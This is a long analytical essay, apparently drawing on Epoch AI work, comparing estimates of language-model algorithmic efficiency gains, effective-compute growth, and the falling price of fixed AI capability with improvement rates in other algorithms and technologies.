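Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Anson Ho, collects the main estimates of efficiency gains in language models. Ho worked on several of them, including those in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many benchmarks into one capability scale.

| Estimate | k | Growth factor | Range of growth factors |
|---|---|---|---|
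| Epoch AI's 2024 study | 1.10 | 3 | 1.5–64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 1.10 | 3 | 2–40 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, statistical model | 1.79 | 6 | 2–50 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, direct observation | 2.30 | 10 | 2–400 |
| Ho's overall guess, 2026 | 2.30 | 10 | 2–50 |
| Scher's overall guess, 2025 | 3.00 | 20 | 2–200 |

The ranges are of different kinds. For example, Ho's and Scher's are 80 percent intervals based on judgement, while the range for direct observation runs from the lowest value to the highest. But every range includes annual growth of 2 times, which is only slightly faster than optical telecommunication, and annual growth of more than 30 times.

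Official and industry figures mostly fall near the lower estimates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a gain of twofold to sixfold a year. In 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about fourfold a year (k = 1.39). Tadepalli pools four estimates into k = 0.92 (growth factor 2.5). He focuses mostly on one by Gundlach and colleagues, who estimated from open-model prices that the compute needed to run a model at a given level of performance falls about threefold a year.

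One reason for the spread is a shortage of data. Leading developers rarely disclose training compute, so many of the fitted lines pass through only a few points. GPT-5, for example, came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. If compute fell fivefold every month, it would fall by a factor of about 240 million in a year (k = 19.3). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* calls the direct method "quite unreliable" for this reason.

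Estimates are highest when they measure how quickly developers catch up with a capability that some model already has. Scher found a median efficiency gain of 16-fold a year (k = 2.77) across capability levels for models from 2023 to 2025. A weighted average of the same rates gives about 60-fold a year (k = 4.1), although the rate for one level was about 30,000-fold.

Catching up is easier than reaching a capability for the first time, partly because of distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's performance with 3 percent of the training compute. Estimates of efficiency gains usually count only the small model's compute, although the small model could not exist without the large one. They are therefore a better measure of how fast a capability spreads to developers with smaller budgets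 than of the minimum compute needed to reach it first.

The statistical estimates have a different weakness. Epoch AI's 2024 model treats all developers as equally skilled in a given year, but some have better methods and data, and those developers may also have more compute. Parker Whitfill has argued that this could bias the estimate in either direction, and that true growth could be up to nine times slower than estimated. Ho, a co-author of the 2024 study, calls the objection potentially devastating.

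The estimates may also be too low, because none fully captures improvements made after the main training run, such as teaching models to reason at length before they answer. Early on, that technique raised scores on some science and mathematics benchmarks about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have. But developers may tune newer models to do well on benchmarks, which would exaggerate the savings on ordinary work.

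### Gains that grow with scale

Epoch AI's 2024 study implies that language-model training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for that figure by testing the inventions behind it.

The first experiments were ablations, which remove one component at a time to measure how much extra compute the model then needs. On a small Transformer, most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the individual savings, including the one from replacing the older LSTM design with the Transformer, gave a factor of 21.7, but all the changes together saved only a factor of 7.9. Adding estimates for untested inventions raised the total at small scale to about 76, still far below 22,000.

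When LSTMs and Transformers were trained at a range of sizes, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach an easy text-prediction target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale because its errors fell faster as compute increased.

A short derivation shows how this affects k. Suppose the LSTM's error, above the minimum that no model can avoid, is aC^(−α), and the Transformer's is bC^(−β), with β larger than α. Setting the two errors equal shows that the Transformer saves a factor of

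f(C) = constant × C^(1 − α/β)

where C is the compute that the LSTM would need. If C grows at a logarithmic rate g, the measured saving grows at (1 − α/β)g a year, even if nobody invents anything. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the efficiency of modern Transformers relative to LSTMs grows by 63 percent a year (k = 0.49) as compute grows 4.1-fold (g = 1.41). The exponent is therefore about 0.35, and every tenfold increase in compute roughly doubles the Transformer's advantage.

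Extrapolated to the compute of notable models in 2023, about 10^22 operations, their results account for a total gain of 3,360 times.

| Source of the gain, 2012–2023 | Factor | Contribution to k | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving from LSTMs to Transformers | 352 | 0.53 | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and training data | 3.7 | 0.12 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 | 0.09 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 0.74 | 100% |

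The better balance between model size and training data dates from 2022, when researchers found that developers had been building models too large for the amount of data they trained on. Like the Transformer, it saves more at larger scales. The total of k = 0.74 (growth factor 2.1) is somewhat below the 0.91 that a 22,000-fold gain over the same 11 years implies. At 10^16 operations, a budget a million times smaller, the gain could be as little as 20 times, or k = 0.27 (growth factor 1.31). The frontier rate would be the highest on the MIT list, and the small-scale rate would be about the same as that of optical storage.

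The choice of baseline matters just as much. A mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each word, needs about half the compute of an ordinary Transformer at any scale. Because this saving doesn't grow with scale, a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models doesn't improve relative to ordinary Transformers, even though it improves by 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs.

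If this account is right, much of the measured gain in algorithmic efficiency comes partly from increases in scale. Developers needed an invention to benefit from larger scale, but they got most of the benefit by buying more compute.

The main doubt is whether the results hold at large scale. The LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 operations, so the totals for 2023 require extrapolating by about five orders of magnitude, which Ho calls heroic. He also points out that models improved considerably in 2025 without much growth in training compute, which gains from scale can't explain. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings for large LSTMs might narrow the gap. Even if the difference between the exponents is 25 percent larger or smaller, however, the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain the researchers can explain. The experiments support the direction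 of the effect well, but the factor of 352 is much less certain.

Genewein and colleagues take nearly the opposite view and attribute most efficiency gains to many small changes that add up. The small changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested don't add up to much, but they tested only a few and stopped at 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, supports Gundlach and colleagues' finding. It estimates that, apart from the Transformer and the corrected balance, changes to the core training method since 2018 have improved efficiency by less than a factor of ten, or about 30 percent a year (k = 0.26). It also rejects Amodei's figure, because a fourfold gain each year would compound to about 16,000-fold over seven years. That objection is weaker if Amodei meant only the current pace, as some of the essay's readers suggested.

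### Better data or better algorithms

Much of what researchers call algorithmic progress may come from better training data. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) makes this argument, though Millidge thought that new architectures and training methods had recently begun to contribute more. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured the gains from newer data and newer model recipes separately. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published recipe and one public text collection, then trained models on different combinations. Because the texts differed, they couldn't compare the models by how well each predicted its own data, so they used the average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With up to 10^19 operations per model, newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of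 12 over the six years (k = 0.41 per year), and newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7 (k = 0.22). Together they reduced it by a factor of 1.57 a year (k = 0.45), which is less than the sum of the two rates, just as the combined ablations saved less than the product of their separate savings.

That is less than half of Epoch AI's 2024 rate, although the experiment includes better data. Patel and Han offer several reasons. Many model improvements help mainly with large training runs, for example by keeping them stable, which a small experiment can't show. Their test also leaves out text written by AI models and new material from human experts, both of which developers now use heavily. The result also depends on the benchmarks. The Pile, a collection that added scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than the much smaller collection it followed, probably because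 the tests were mainly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English.

A practical example gives a slightly higher rate. Seven years after OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, Andrej Karpathy's nanochat matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73 instead of about $43,000. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes a factor of about six to cheaper hardware, which leaves a factor of about 100 for software and data, or k = 0.66 (growth factor 1.9). The essay roughly estimates that data contributed the largest share of that 100, a factor of eight.

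Better data is a legitimate part of AI's improvement when comparing it with other technologies. The hybrid corn series likewise includes the higher yields farmers get by sowing better seed on the same land. But including better data means that a rate of improvement for "algorithms" in AI covers more than a rate for sorting or factoring, where the input is given and only the method can change.

### The record of other algorithms

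*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013) examines logic problems, game playing, factoring, physics simulation, operations research and machine learning. In most areas where Grace could separate algorithmic gains from hardware gains, the algorithmic gains were 50 to 100 percent as large. If k is 0.35 for hardware, it would be roughly 0.17 to 0.35 for algorithms.

Grace's best-controlled data come from competitions in Boolean satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. Organisers ran competing programs on fixed hardware and published the times. Grace compared the contests of 2007, 2009 and 2011, which produced about 190,000 results. Performance rose by 5 to 15 percent a year (k = 0.05 to 0.14), depending on the type of problem. Surveys based on problems chosen in retrospect showed much faster progress.

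Solvers for mixed integer programming improved far more. These programs find the best plan when some quantities must be whole numbers, such as how many trucks to send on each route. On modern problems and modern hardware, some solvers roughly doubled in speed every year (k = 0.69, growth factor 2). The evidence included a comparison of versions of CPLEX, a commercial solver, on 1,852 problems. Grace warns that people noticed this field because its progress was so fast, and that solvers for other optimisation problems improved less consistently.

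Linear programming, where all quantities can be fractions, had a similar reputation. In 2010 a council of advisers to the US president wrote that in many areas the gains from better algorithms had "vastly exceeded" those from faster processors. Sherry and Thompson (2021) point out in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* that the council based this claim on linear solvers alone.

Sherry and Thompson identified 113 algorithm families from 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. Each family is a group of methods that give exact solutions to the same problem. They counted a new method as an improvement only if it reduced the number of operations needed in the worst case as the input grows. They calculated each family's average yearly improvement rate by comparing the number of operations that its first and latest methods need for an input of size n. They excluded three families whose methods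 were too different to compare, which left 110.

| Input size | Median k | Growth factor | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 0.06 | 1.06 | 18% |
| 1 million | 0.14 | 1.15 | 30% |
| 1 billion | 0.25 | 1.28 | 43% |

The distribution around these medians is very uneven. Just under half of the families had barely improved, while 14 percent had improved by more than 1,000 percent a year (k above 2.40). In most of the fast group, the work required by the first method grew exponentially with the size of the input, and a later method reduced this to growth as a power of the size. Algorithms for building optimal search trees went from exponential to nearly linear growth in 1971 alone.

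Progress has slowed since the 1970s, when researchers improved 34 percent of the known algorithm families, a higher share than in later decades. According to *Algorithm Improvement* (2022), a related keynote talk, nearly two thirds of the problems studied already have an algorithm that is as good as theoretically possible, apart from constant factors.

Counting operations this way ignores those constant factors, which could make a new method slower in practice. Sherry and Thompson reconstructed the full number of steps for 65 percent of the families and found that including the constants hardly changed the improvements. Matrix multiplication is an exception, because earlier methods with better exponents had constants too large for practical use. AI produced further asymptotic results in late 2026, such as OpenAI's proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4, but these don't yet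 give a practical yearly rate of improvement because the exponent doesn't include the constant factor.

### Why one family can have several rates

Suppose a method introduced 40 years ago needed n² operations, and researchers have since replaced it with one that needs n. The new method saves a factor of n, so the annual rate of improvement is k = ln(n)/40, which depends only on the amount of data. For a thousand items, k is 0.17, which is slower than Moore's law. It is 0.35 for a million items, which is level with Moore's law, and 0.52 for a billion, which is well ahead of it. In a real example, the improvement in nearest-neighbour search, which finds the most similar item in a collection, ranges from 15 times for a hundred items to about four million times for a hundred million.

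Language models follow the same pattern, with compute in place of n. Sherry and Thompson keep n fixed, whereas estimates for language models usually use the larger scales that developers reach each year. If the data of the user in the example above grew 4.1-fold a year, the saving from that one old invention would appear to grow at k = 1.41, faster than Epoch AI's 2024 rate for language models. A fair comparison with other algorithms requires a fixed scale, and the only estimates made at a fixed scale come from small experiments.

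Scale may also affect how quickly researchers find better methods. The blog post *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms* suggests that there may always be plenty of good ideas, most of them too expensive to test until hardware improves. This would explain why Grace found gains of similar size from hardware and algorithms. It would also fit the finding that the Transformer's modest advantage over the LSTM in a small test becomes large in a big one.

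### Whether machine learning is unusual

| Series | k | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability solvers, 2007–2011 | 0.05–0.14 | 1.05–1.15 |
| Median algorithm family, a billion items | 0.25 | 1.28 |
| Language models at 10^16 operations, 2012–2023 | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| Retrained language models, 2019–2025 | 0.45 | 1.57 |
| Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 0.54 | 1.72 |
| Mixed integer solvers | 0.69 | 2.0 |
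| Language models at frontier scale, from experiments | 0.74 | 2.1 |
| Language models, Epoch AI's 2024 study | 0.99 | 2.7 |
| Fastest 14% of algorithm families | above 2.40 | above 11 |

Machine learning's rate of improvement is near or above the highest rates for physical technologies. The frontier estimates exceed every rate in the MIT set, and even OpenAI's older figure for image recognition would rank second there. Machine learning is also improving fast compared with other algorithms, but about 15 of Sherry and Thompson's 110 algorithm families have a higher average rate than even Ho's guess of ten times a year. The patent-based predictions for software, though uncertain, also suggest that high rates are common in that field.

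Those 15 or so families are imperfect comparisons because many started from brute force, which is easy to beat. AlexNet and the LSTM were already strong methods when the measurements of machine learning began, so a similar rate of improvement from there is more impressive. However, OpenAI's measure leaves out machine learning's equivalent of the first jump from brute force, when a task goes from impossible at any realistic budget to possible but expensive.

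Mixed integer solvers are probably the closest match. Their developers also started from working programs, improved them in many ways and tested them on practical problems, doubling their speed about once a year. Gundlach and colleagues found almost the same rate for language models at the frontier. Both fields attracted attention because they were improving quickly, so neither shows what is typical of algorithms, but together they suggest that a k of about 0.7 is within the normal range for a successful algorithm. A tenfold improvement every year, sustained for a decade on a fixed task and at a fixed scale, would be much harder to match, and nobody has yet measured such a rate in machine learning.

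## Combining hardware, spending and algorithms into effective compute

Effective compute is a single measure that combines larger training runs with better algorithms. It currently grows about 15-fold a year, a rate (k = 2.71) roughly four times that of optical telecommunication. Nearly half of that growth comes from bigger budgets. Without them, k is about 1.5 (4.5-fold growth a year), or less if the gains from algorithms depend on scale. This lower rate still combines two technologies, hardware and algorithms, while the MIT and Santa Fe datasets list most technologies separately.

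### Multiplying the factors

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency relative to a base year:

E(t) = C(t) × A(t)

Effective compute is A × C, where C is the number of operations in a training run and A is the efficiency of algorithms relative to a base year. If the base year is 2020 and algorithms become three times as efficient every year, A is 27 in 2023. A model trained that year with 10^24 operations has an effective compute of 2.7 × 10^25, which is the number of operations a developer would have needed to train an equally good model with 2020 methods.

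Effective compute (E) is training compute (C) multiplied by algorithmic efficiency (A), so ln E = ln C + ln A. The yearly growth factors therefore multiply, and the values of k add. Training compute grows fivefold a year (k = 1.61) and algorithmic efficiency, by the usual estimate, threefold (k = 1.10), so effective compute grows 15-fold a year (k = 2.71).

Some estimates also include improvements made after training. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the challenges of very rapid AI progress, multiplies 4.5-fold growth in training compute by a threefold gain from algorithms and another threefold gain from post-training enhancements, such as tool use and better prompting. It reports the result as more than 30-fold a year, and the exact product is 40.5 (k = 3.70).

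The last factor is an informal estimate from Anthropic, and it may overlap with the others. When Gundlach and colleagues combined several training improvements, the total saving was only about two thirds of what the separate savings predicted, measured on a logarithmic scale. If the two threefold gains overlapped as much, the product would be about 20 instead of 40. Many post-training enhancements also use more computation each time the model runs, so users pay for part of the gain.

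### Removing the growth in spending

Replacing training compute with computing power per dollar removes the effect of spending. Chips deliver 1.49 times as much computing power per dollar each year (k = 0.40), and multiplying that by the threefold yearly gain from algorithms gives 4.5 (k = 1.50). Epoch AI's earlier chip estimate of 1.37 gives 4.1 (k = 1.41). In both cases, the cost of training a model to a fixed standard falls by more than three quarters each year.

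Only this lower rate is comparable with the price-performance entries in the datasets, which also measure how much more the same money buys each year.

### How the same growth can count twice

Adding the values of k separates the contributions properly only if growth in one factor doesn't cause growth in another. The Transformer doesn't meet this condition. Gundlach and colleagues found that its advantage over the older LSTM design grows about 0.35 times as fast as compute. That advantage would therefore keep growing with compute even if developers already used Transformers and nobody invented anything else.

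| Calculation | Compute k | Efficiency k | Effective compute k | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budgets keep growing | 1.41 | 0.49 | 1.90 | 6.7 |
| Spending removed from compute only | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 2.4 |
| Budgets really stay constant | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.54 | 1.7 |

The second row still includes some of the effect of spending. Larger budgets raised measured efficiency as well as compute, and subtracting them only from compute leaves their effect on efficiency in the result, which is therefore about 65 percent too high.

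The 4.5-fold rate may contain the same error, because the threefold gain from algorithms comes from models whose training runs were growing. To remove all the effect of spending, the efficiency gain must be measured at a fixed scale. Gundlach and colleagues' results imply k = 0.74 for runs of about 10^22 operations and as little as 0.27 for runs of 10^16. Adding 0.40 for chips gives combined rates of 1.14 (growth factor 3.1) for the large runs and 0.67 (growth factor 2.0) for the small ones. The rate for small runs is almost the same as that of optical telecommunication.

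Because gains vary with scale, k also depends on which old algorithm the base year represents. If gains were the same at every scale, changing the base year would not change k.

### Efficiency as the unexplained remainder

Researchers usually infer algorithmic efficiency from the growth in capabilities that compute doesn't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) compares this with how economists estimate productivity from the growth in output that labour and capital don't explain. Researchers who overestimate the effect of compute will therefore underestimate the effect of algorithms, and vice versa.

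Epoch AI's Capabilities Index shows how large the error can be. Cunningham and colleagues find that the index rises by about 6.5 points when the natural logarithm of training compute rises by one. Epoch AI reports that the best scores have risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in late 2024. Dividing 14 by 6.5 gives k = 2.15 for effective compute. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, algorithms would account for the remaining 0.54 (growth factor 1.7). With a slope of 5.2 instead of 6.5, the rate for algorithms would double to 1.08.

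The slope of 6.5 is probably too steep. Models without reasoning improved by 6 points a year, which at that slope would imply k = 0.92 for effective compute, less than the usual growth of training compute alone. A likely reason is that larger models also tend to be newer, so in a simple comparison across models, some of the gains from algorithms are counted as gains from compute.

A similar problem can arise among models of the same age if developers choose their compute based on the quality of their methods, as Whitfill (2025) explains in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. Estimates overstate the effect of compute if developers with the best methods also train the largest models, and understate it if those developers use less compute because they need less.

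### Gains that need scale

Multiplying C by A also assumes that algorithmic gains don't depend on scale or on the performance target. According to *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), OpenAI's estimates of the pace of progress in image recognition might differ about tenfold between easy and difficult targets.

Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme example to show how multiplying algorithm quality by compute can mislead. Let A be algorithm quality and T be training compute, and suppose capability equals the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A again to 1,000 adds nothing until someone can afford a larger training run, although A times T would rise to 100,000.

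Algorithms may work better in large training runs partly because developers have wanted to train ever larger models. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers facing a lasting shortage of compute might find methods that work better in small runs, as some academic laboratories do now. The past dependence on scale is therefore uncertain evidence of what would happen if budgets stopped growing.

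### Compute for experiments

Developers also need computing power to find better algorithms. In 2024, about 90 percent of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments and other work outside final training runs, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model algorithmic progress as if experimental compute were its only input. After an adjustment period, their model gives

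k for algorithms = (λ/β) × k for experimental compute

where λ measures how much faster research goes with more compute, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If growth in experimental compute halves, algorithmic progress eventually halves too.

Suppose experimental compute has grown as fast as training compute, at 1.61. A rate of 1.10 for algorithms then implies that λ/β is 0.68. If budgets stopped growing, experimental compute would grow only as fast as chips improved, at 0.40, and algorithmic progress would slow to 0.27. Effective compute per dollar would grow at 0.67, which matches the rate for small training runs only by coincidence.

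That is a pessimistic case because researchers also contribute to algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues call their assumption contestable and sketch a version that includes staff. If staff and experiments were equally important, and staff kept growing at its recent rate of about 0.86, the same freeze in computing budgets would slow algorithmic progress to about 0.56. Effective compute per dollar would then grow at 0.96 (growth factor 2.6).

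These lower rates are forecasts of what would happen under a freeze, so they shouldn't replace the historical rate in a comparison with other technologies. Progress in fields from farming to semiconductors has also required ever more research, yet Moore's law isn't adjusted for that effort. The effect of larger training runs on measured efficiency should be subtracted, however, because it comes from buying more compute, which the comparison is supposed to hold constant.

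### What economic models assume

Economists have recently used effective compute to study whether AI could speed up its own development. Several of their models hold the number of chips fixed, so effective compute can grow only through better software.

Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year and that research inputs have also tripled, so each doubling of research effort doubles efficiency. Progress would then accelerate without more chips or people if a one-point rise in the Capabilities Index made research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimate that the recent effect has been about 9 percent, even using an AI company's survey result that probably overstates the benefit. The 15 percent threshold depends on the slope of 6.5, and a slope of 5.2 would raise it to about 19 percent.

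Tadepalli uses "effective compute" for the computing power that runs AI researchers, so the relevant efficiency is the cost of using an AI model. In Tadepalli's analysis, a self-sustaining acceleration requires efficiency to grow at least as fast as research effort has grown. The central estimates are 0.92 for efficiency and 0.86 for research staff, so this condition is barely met. AI must also take over research tasks quickly enough. The acceleration occurs in 49 percent of simulations, ranging from none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth to 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. One of the four estimates behind the 0.92 is only 0.09, and it covers the part of Gundlach and colleagues' gain that doesn't depend on scale.

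*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives a much higher rate, with training efficiency doubling every 4.5 months from software alone (k = 1.85, growth factor 6.3). Its model ignores possible shortages of compute and data.

These rates could change once AI does the research. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, reviews models in which the amount of AI labour equals compute times efficiency (A). If compute is fixed, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ − β), where λ now refers to research labour. This rate rises as A rises if λ is larger than β, and falls if λ is smaller. When λ is larger, A reaches infinity in a finite time, but Ord shows that this result depends on the choice of formula. If the growth rate of A is instead proportional to the logarithm of A, A grows faster than exponentially but never becomes infinite. Ord also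 notes that such models describe AI getting cheaper to run and leave out AI getting more intelligent.

Other models let compute grow again. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes the extra research that a richer economy can finance. In the paper's simple simulation, automating all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity, meaning infinite growth in the model, within six years.

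### Compound rates for other technologies

AI's rate of improvement, excluding spending, combines better chips with better training methods. Ordinary computing also improved through both faster machines and better programs, but the datasets cover only the machines. A fairer comparison adds the rate of algorithmic improvement to the rate of hardware improvement in both cases.

| Task | Algorithms k | Computing per dollar k | Combined k | Growth factor |
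|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median algorithm family, a billion items | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 2.4 |
| Mixed integer programming | 0.69 | 0.64 | 1.33 | 3.8 |
| Language models, runs of 10^16 operations | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 2.0 |
| Language models, runs of 10^22 operations | 0.74 | 0.40 | 1.14 | 3.1 |
| Language models, usual estimate | 1.10 | 0.40 | 1.50 | 4.5 |

The first two rows use Nordhaus's hardware rate for 1980 to 2006. The algorithm rates cover different years, so the sums are rough. Even so, for someone solving planning problems with mixed integer programs, hardware and algorithms together probably improved at close to the usual estimate for AI, and faster than the estimates from Gundlach and colleagues' experiments. AI's compound rate is unusual compared with single entries in the datasets, but much less unusual compared with the combined rate for a successful program running on improving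 computers.

Most technologies outside computing would still be far behind. The median rate in the MIT set is about 0.15, so a product that combined two typical technologies would improve at about 0.30. Few pairs would come close to 1.5.

The MIT researchers treated the machines that run software as a separate domain, so a consistent comparison with their list uses separate rates for AI's chips and algorithms, 0.40 and 1.10. The compound rate of 1.50 is better compared with other compound rates, such as the 1.33 for mixed integer programming. There is still a reasonable case for comparing the compound rate with the list, because some single entries already combine several kinds of progress. Better lasers, fibres and amplifiers all raise the capacity of optical telecommunication, and the MIT researchers count them together because a buyer wants the capacity. Someone who wants a trained model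 likewise benefits from both chips and algorithms.

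## The falling price of a fixed level of AI capability

Most customers pay for answers rather than train models, and the price of answers of a given quality has fallen faster than chips or training methods have improved. The best recent estimate is that this price falls 13-fold each year (k = 2.57), about four times the rate of improvement in optical telecommunication. Other estimates of k range from about 0.5 to almost 7. Much of this spread depends on whether researchers track the cheapest adequate model or the typical one, and for how long.

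### Pricing a benchmark score

AI developers charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. Token prices alone don't give an improvement rate, because the models keep getting better. To hold capability fixed, researchers choose a benchmark score, find the cheapest model that reaches it at each date, and fit a straight line to the logarithm of its price over time. The improvement rate, k, is the negative of the line's slope.

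In 2025, Epoch AI tracked the price of reaching fixed scores on six benchmarks: GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science questions), MMLU (general knowledge), two sets of mathematics problems, HumanEval (programming) and Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers. Each record score on a benchmark became a threshold. For each threshold, Epoch AI listed every model that reached it at a lower price than any before, and fitted a line to the prices if there were at least four. It weighted the price of input tokens three times as heavily as that of output tokens. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) gives the period as April 2023 to March 2025, although a few prices are older.

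The price of a fixed level of AI capability fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year (k = 2.20 to 6.80), depending on the benchmark and threshold, with a median of 50-fold (k = 3.91). The rates below come from fits to Epoch AI's listed prices.

| Score to match | Period | Lowest price per million tokens | k | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU | March 2023–October 2024 | $2.00 to $0.07 | 2.2 | 9 |
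| GPT-3 on MMLU | November 2021–October 2024 | $60 to $0.07 | 2.5 | 12 |
| GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond | March 2023–December 2024 | $37.50 to $0.12 | 3.7 | 40 |
| GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond | May–December 2024 | $7.50 to $0.12 | 6.8 | 900 |

The 40-fold rate is the study's main example. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, and 21 months later a small model called Phi 4 beat its score for $0.12. Those two prices give k = ln(312.5)/1.75 = 3.28 (growth factor 27). The line through all six record prices is steeper, at about 3.7, which corresponds to the 40-fold rate. The price fell unevenly. On a logarithmic scale, two thirds of the fall happened in eleven weeks in early 2024, when the lowest price dropped from $6.00 to $0.13. The price then fell by only one cent over the next seven months.

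The 900-fold yearly rate needs even more careful interpretation because it comes from four models in seven months, during which the price fell about 60-fold. It assumes that the same pace would have continued for another five months.

Using only prices from 2024 onwards raised the median rate of price decline to 200-fold a year (k = 5.30). Epoch AI interpreted this as a recent acceleration, but later data show much lower rates.

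### The newer estimate

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) measure the price of answering a whole question instead of the price per token, so a model that writes longer answers counts as more expensive. They cover five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess. The full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), estimates that the price of a fixed level of capability has fallen by an average of about 47 percent a quarter since 2023.

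| Price | Fall per quarter | k | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| All benchmarks | 47% | 2.57 | 13 |
| Mathematics | 50–52% | 2.77–2.94 | 16–19 |
| Games | 39–43% | 1.95–2.30 | 7–10 |
| Just after a model first reaches a score | 66% | 4.32 | 75 |
| Two years later | 32% | 1.55 | 4.7 |

The last two rows probably explain much of the difference from the 2025 study. All but one of that study's series lasted less than two years, so they mostly covered the steep early fall. In the exception, the price of matching GPT-3's score on MMLU fell 12-fold a year over almost three years, close to the newer average.

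The price can still fall very quickly in individual cases. In January 2025, one of OpenAI's o3 models scored 75 percent on GPQA Diamond at an average cost of $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question. Roodman and Bye calculate that the price fell 725-fold, or at least 80-fold a year (k = 4.39).

They suggest that developers can charge a premium for a new capability until competitors catch up. If so, part of the early fall in price comes from shrinking profit margins and would have happened even if nobody had found a cheaper way to run a model.

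### Separating technology from competition

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to measure how much of the fall comes from better technology. They recovered old token prices from archived web pages for April 2024 to November 2025, taking the cheapest provider each time, and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark. They then fitted

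ln(price of running the benchmark) = β0 + β1 × ln(s/(1 − s)) + β2 × t

where s is the model's score as a fraction and t is time in years. Since the score is in the equation, β2 describes how the price changes at a constant score, and k = −β2. The main results leave out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price. This is close to the MIT group's practice of fitting only record-breaking points.

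The researchers then repeated the fit with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Several companies usually host the same open-weight model, so none of them can charge much more than the computing costs. The researchers attribute the difference between the fits to competition reducing the profit margins of closed-model developers. Finally, they divided out a 30 percent yearly fall in hardware costs (k = 0.36).

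| Step | GPQA Diamond: k (growth factor) | Mock AIME: k (growth factor) |
|---|---|---|
| All models at the price frontier | 1.67 (5.3) | 2.46 (11.7) |
| Open-weight models only | 1.53 (4.6) | 1.54 (4.7) |
| Hardware costs removed | 1.17 (3.2) | 1.19 (3.3) |

Mock AIME is a practice version of an American high-school mathematics contest. Market competition appears to explain more than a third of the fall in the price of a given Mock AIME score, but less than a tenth of the fall for GPQA Diamond. After adjusting for competition, the price falls about threefold a year on both benchmarks. Gundlach and colleagues call this remaining decline algorithmic progress, broadly defined to include better training data and smaller models.

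The remainder is uncertain, with a 90 percent interval for GPQA Diamond of 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold a year (k = 0.43 to 1.91). The threefold rate also applies only to the best offers a careful buyer could find. Among all open-weight models, the price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell only 1.2-fold a year (k = 0.19), more slowly than hardware costs did. The researchers argue, plausibly, that many developers were improving something else, such as speed.

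Prices also fell at very different rates for different scores. The price of reaching the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores fell 31-fold a year (k = 3.43), while the price of reaching the lowest fell 1.7-fold (k = 0.53), slower than the improvement in optical telecommunication. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the estimated fall was 4.7-fold a year (k = 1.54), but with 13 data points the interval was wide enough to include a price increase.

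These rates are mostly well below those in the 2025 study. Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons: they counted the extra tokens that newer models use, their data start a year later, and they had almost ten times as many models per benchmark.

### Why prices fall faster than training costs

The computation needed to train a model to a given standard falls about threefold a year by the usual estimate (k = 1.10), while the price of using such a model falls 13-fold. The two rates differ by 1.47 in k, of which better hardware accounts for only about 0.4.

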